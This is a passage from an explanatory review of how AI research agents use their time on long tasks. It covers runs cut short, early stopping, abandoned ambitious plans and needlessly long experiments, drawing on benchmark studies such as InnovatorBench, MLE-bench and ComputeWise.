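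In one logged run, a time limit led Opus 4.5 to replace an ambitious plan with a modest one. The agent started training a model on 203,178 programming examples, with two passes through the data. After 5 hours and 43 minutes, the run was 38% complete and needed another nine hours, more than the limit allowed. When the command timed out, the agent switched to 20,000 examples and a single pass. Its final attempt used 30,000 examples and raised the model's accuracy from 0% to 37.3%. Someone who saw only the final program might think the agent had never considered a long run.

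### Training runs that agents cut short

InnovatorBench contains 20 research tasks on language models, some of which take agents up to 36 hours. Claude Sonnet 4, the best of the four models tested, averaged about five hours per task, ranging from three hours for collecting data to nine for designing rewards. Average performance kept rising for more than 11 hours, compared with 1.75 hours on a benchmark that asks agents to reproduce published papers. A few long runs presumably account for the later gains.

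Wu, Fu and colleagues give an example they label "impatience". An agent had about 21 hours left and a training run that needed about 10. It noted that progress was very slow and its time limited, decided to look for a simpler method that might train faster, and killed the run. The result was worse than it could have been. This closely matches the behavior that a bias toward quick programs would produce, but it is a single case.

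Agents can also stop a run because they misjudge how long it has taken. In *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026), agents killed training four times after overestimating its running time by a factor of 13 to 42. They had mistaken CPU time, which adds up the time used by every processor core, for elapsed time. A program that keeps 20 cores busy for one minute uses 20 minutes of CPU time. Better time measurements might prevent such mistakes without any change to the agent's rewards.

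Waiting for a long run also depends partly on using tools correctly. On InnovatorBench, Sonnet 4 paused properly while a model trained, but GPT-5 entered a rapid loop of actions as soon as training began, which ended its attempt early.

### Software that keeps agents working

Some agents stop because they treat a research task like a conversation. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which the model qwen3.7-max wrote a hypothesis and a message that it was ready for the next instruction, then ended its turn after about 65 seconds without running any experiments. Nobody was going to reply, although handing control back after each stage makes sense when a user is present.

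Software can fix early stopping by telling the agent to continue. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) tested a simple setup that did this whenever an agent ended its turn before 24 hours were up. With the model GLM 5.2, the setup won medals in 62.5% of 30 MLE-bench competitions, compared with 47.1% for the best of four more elaborate systems.

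Solution quality rose quickly in the first few hours and leveled off after about five to ten hours, with occasional jumps later. Brilliantov and colleagues found that the agents kept proposing comparatively rare techniques, though near the end they shifted toward combining models and other ways of raising the score.

Using less than 24 hours doesn't necessarily lead to worse results. *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026) reports a system that won medals in 17 of the 22 competitions in MLE-bench Lite with a 12-hour limit. The system reused lessons from earlier attempts, so the 12 hours do not include all the work behind its solutions.

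Agents can sustain a project for days if the software handles the waiting. In *Athanor* (2026), a 104-hour project to train language models, agents spent 87% of their session time waiting for jobs and 3.6% reasoning about what to do. Waiting used no tokens, and the system woke an agent when a result arrived.

Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares current models more broadly. Agents tried to improve the optimizer in a variant of the nanoGPT speedrun. The paper measures their progress as the share of the gap between the starting script and the human record that they closed.

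| Model | Gap closed after 24 hours | Gap closed by the end | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 | 24% | 52% | 3.6 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 8% | 1.1 days |

*Best run of each model. The 24-hour percentages are calculated from the published records.*

Fable 5 made about half of its progress after the first day, so a one-day test would have greatly underestimated it. Run lengths do not show whether a model stopped by itself or someone stopped it.

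*ResearchGym* (2026) extended the best run on each of its research tasks by 12 hours and $10 of model use. The results did not improve, and the agents spent much of the extra time on retries.

### Giving up ambitious ideas

An agent's persistence can differ from its ambition. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 six days and $3,000 of model use for each of two research questions. The questions came from unpublished papers, and the researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed the agents' work.

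Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. One had planned 42 hours of exploration and three methods, but settled on the first method after five hours because early results looked promising. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly based on small tests with artificial data. It had 110 hours left but never changed direction again. Each agent spent less than half of its $3,000, and the reviewers clearly rejected both papers.

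The researchers had seen agents commit too early in pilot runs. They therefore told the agents not to start writing for 48 hours unless a second agent judged the exploration sufficient, but this did not solve the problem.

Opus 4.8 shifted to safer ideas within a single project, with no further training, whereas Si and colleagues' agent did so over many updates to its parameters. A model can therefore become less ambitious just by reacting to its own failed experiments, although its original training may have taught it to react that way.

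Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, using software that restarted the agent if it stopped early. The agent spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left, and still did not run large enough experiments. The researchers suspect that agents have a poor sense of what they can do in an hour because they learned from text about people, who work much more slowly. They also doubt that more time would have saved either paper. The study covered only two research questions, so it can't show how common these problems are.

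### Experiments that run too long

Some of the newest models have the opposite problem and spend more time than a task needs. *ComputeWise* (Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues, 2026) asked agents which of nine optimizers to adopt. An optimizer had to reach a lower loss than the current one without making training more than 25% longer. Early measurements ruled out eight of the nine within half an hour of training, so a careful engineer could have answered in 4 hours. Claude Opus 5.5 completed all 50 available training runs and took 19 hours. In each of its three attempts, GPT-6 Astra took more than four times as long as the careful engineer would have.

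The task files called for five runs of each optimizer, so the agents had some reason to do them. But the agents could have started every run and stopped it once the outcome was clear, which would have taken only 6.5 hours.

These tests used simulated GPUs that replayed recorded training runs at their original speed, so an agent still had to wait hours for a result. The results show that current agents don't always prefer quick experiments. They cannot show how often agents waste time in ordinary research, because Pakhomov and colleagues kept only tasks on which agents did so.

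The *ComputeWise* tasks did not mention time, which may explain part of the contrast with InnovatorBench, where the agent complained of limited time. But even when the researchers asked two smaller Claude models to finish as fast as possible, the median run that reached a supported answer took 43% longer than a careful schedule. Asking agents to keep every GPU busy raised the share of GPU time spent on unnecessary work from 21% to 26%.

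Planning worked better. Agents had to write down in advance which early results would make other runs unnecessary, and a program then started and stopped the runs accordingly. Across five models, this removed more than 80% of the extra time. It worked less well when the plan was poor. On a task where 24 of the 49 available runs were enough, 17 of 48 plans led to all 49 because the agents had not scheduled any check on whether they could stop.
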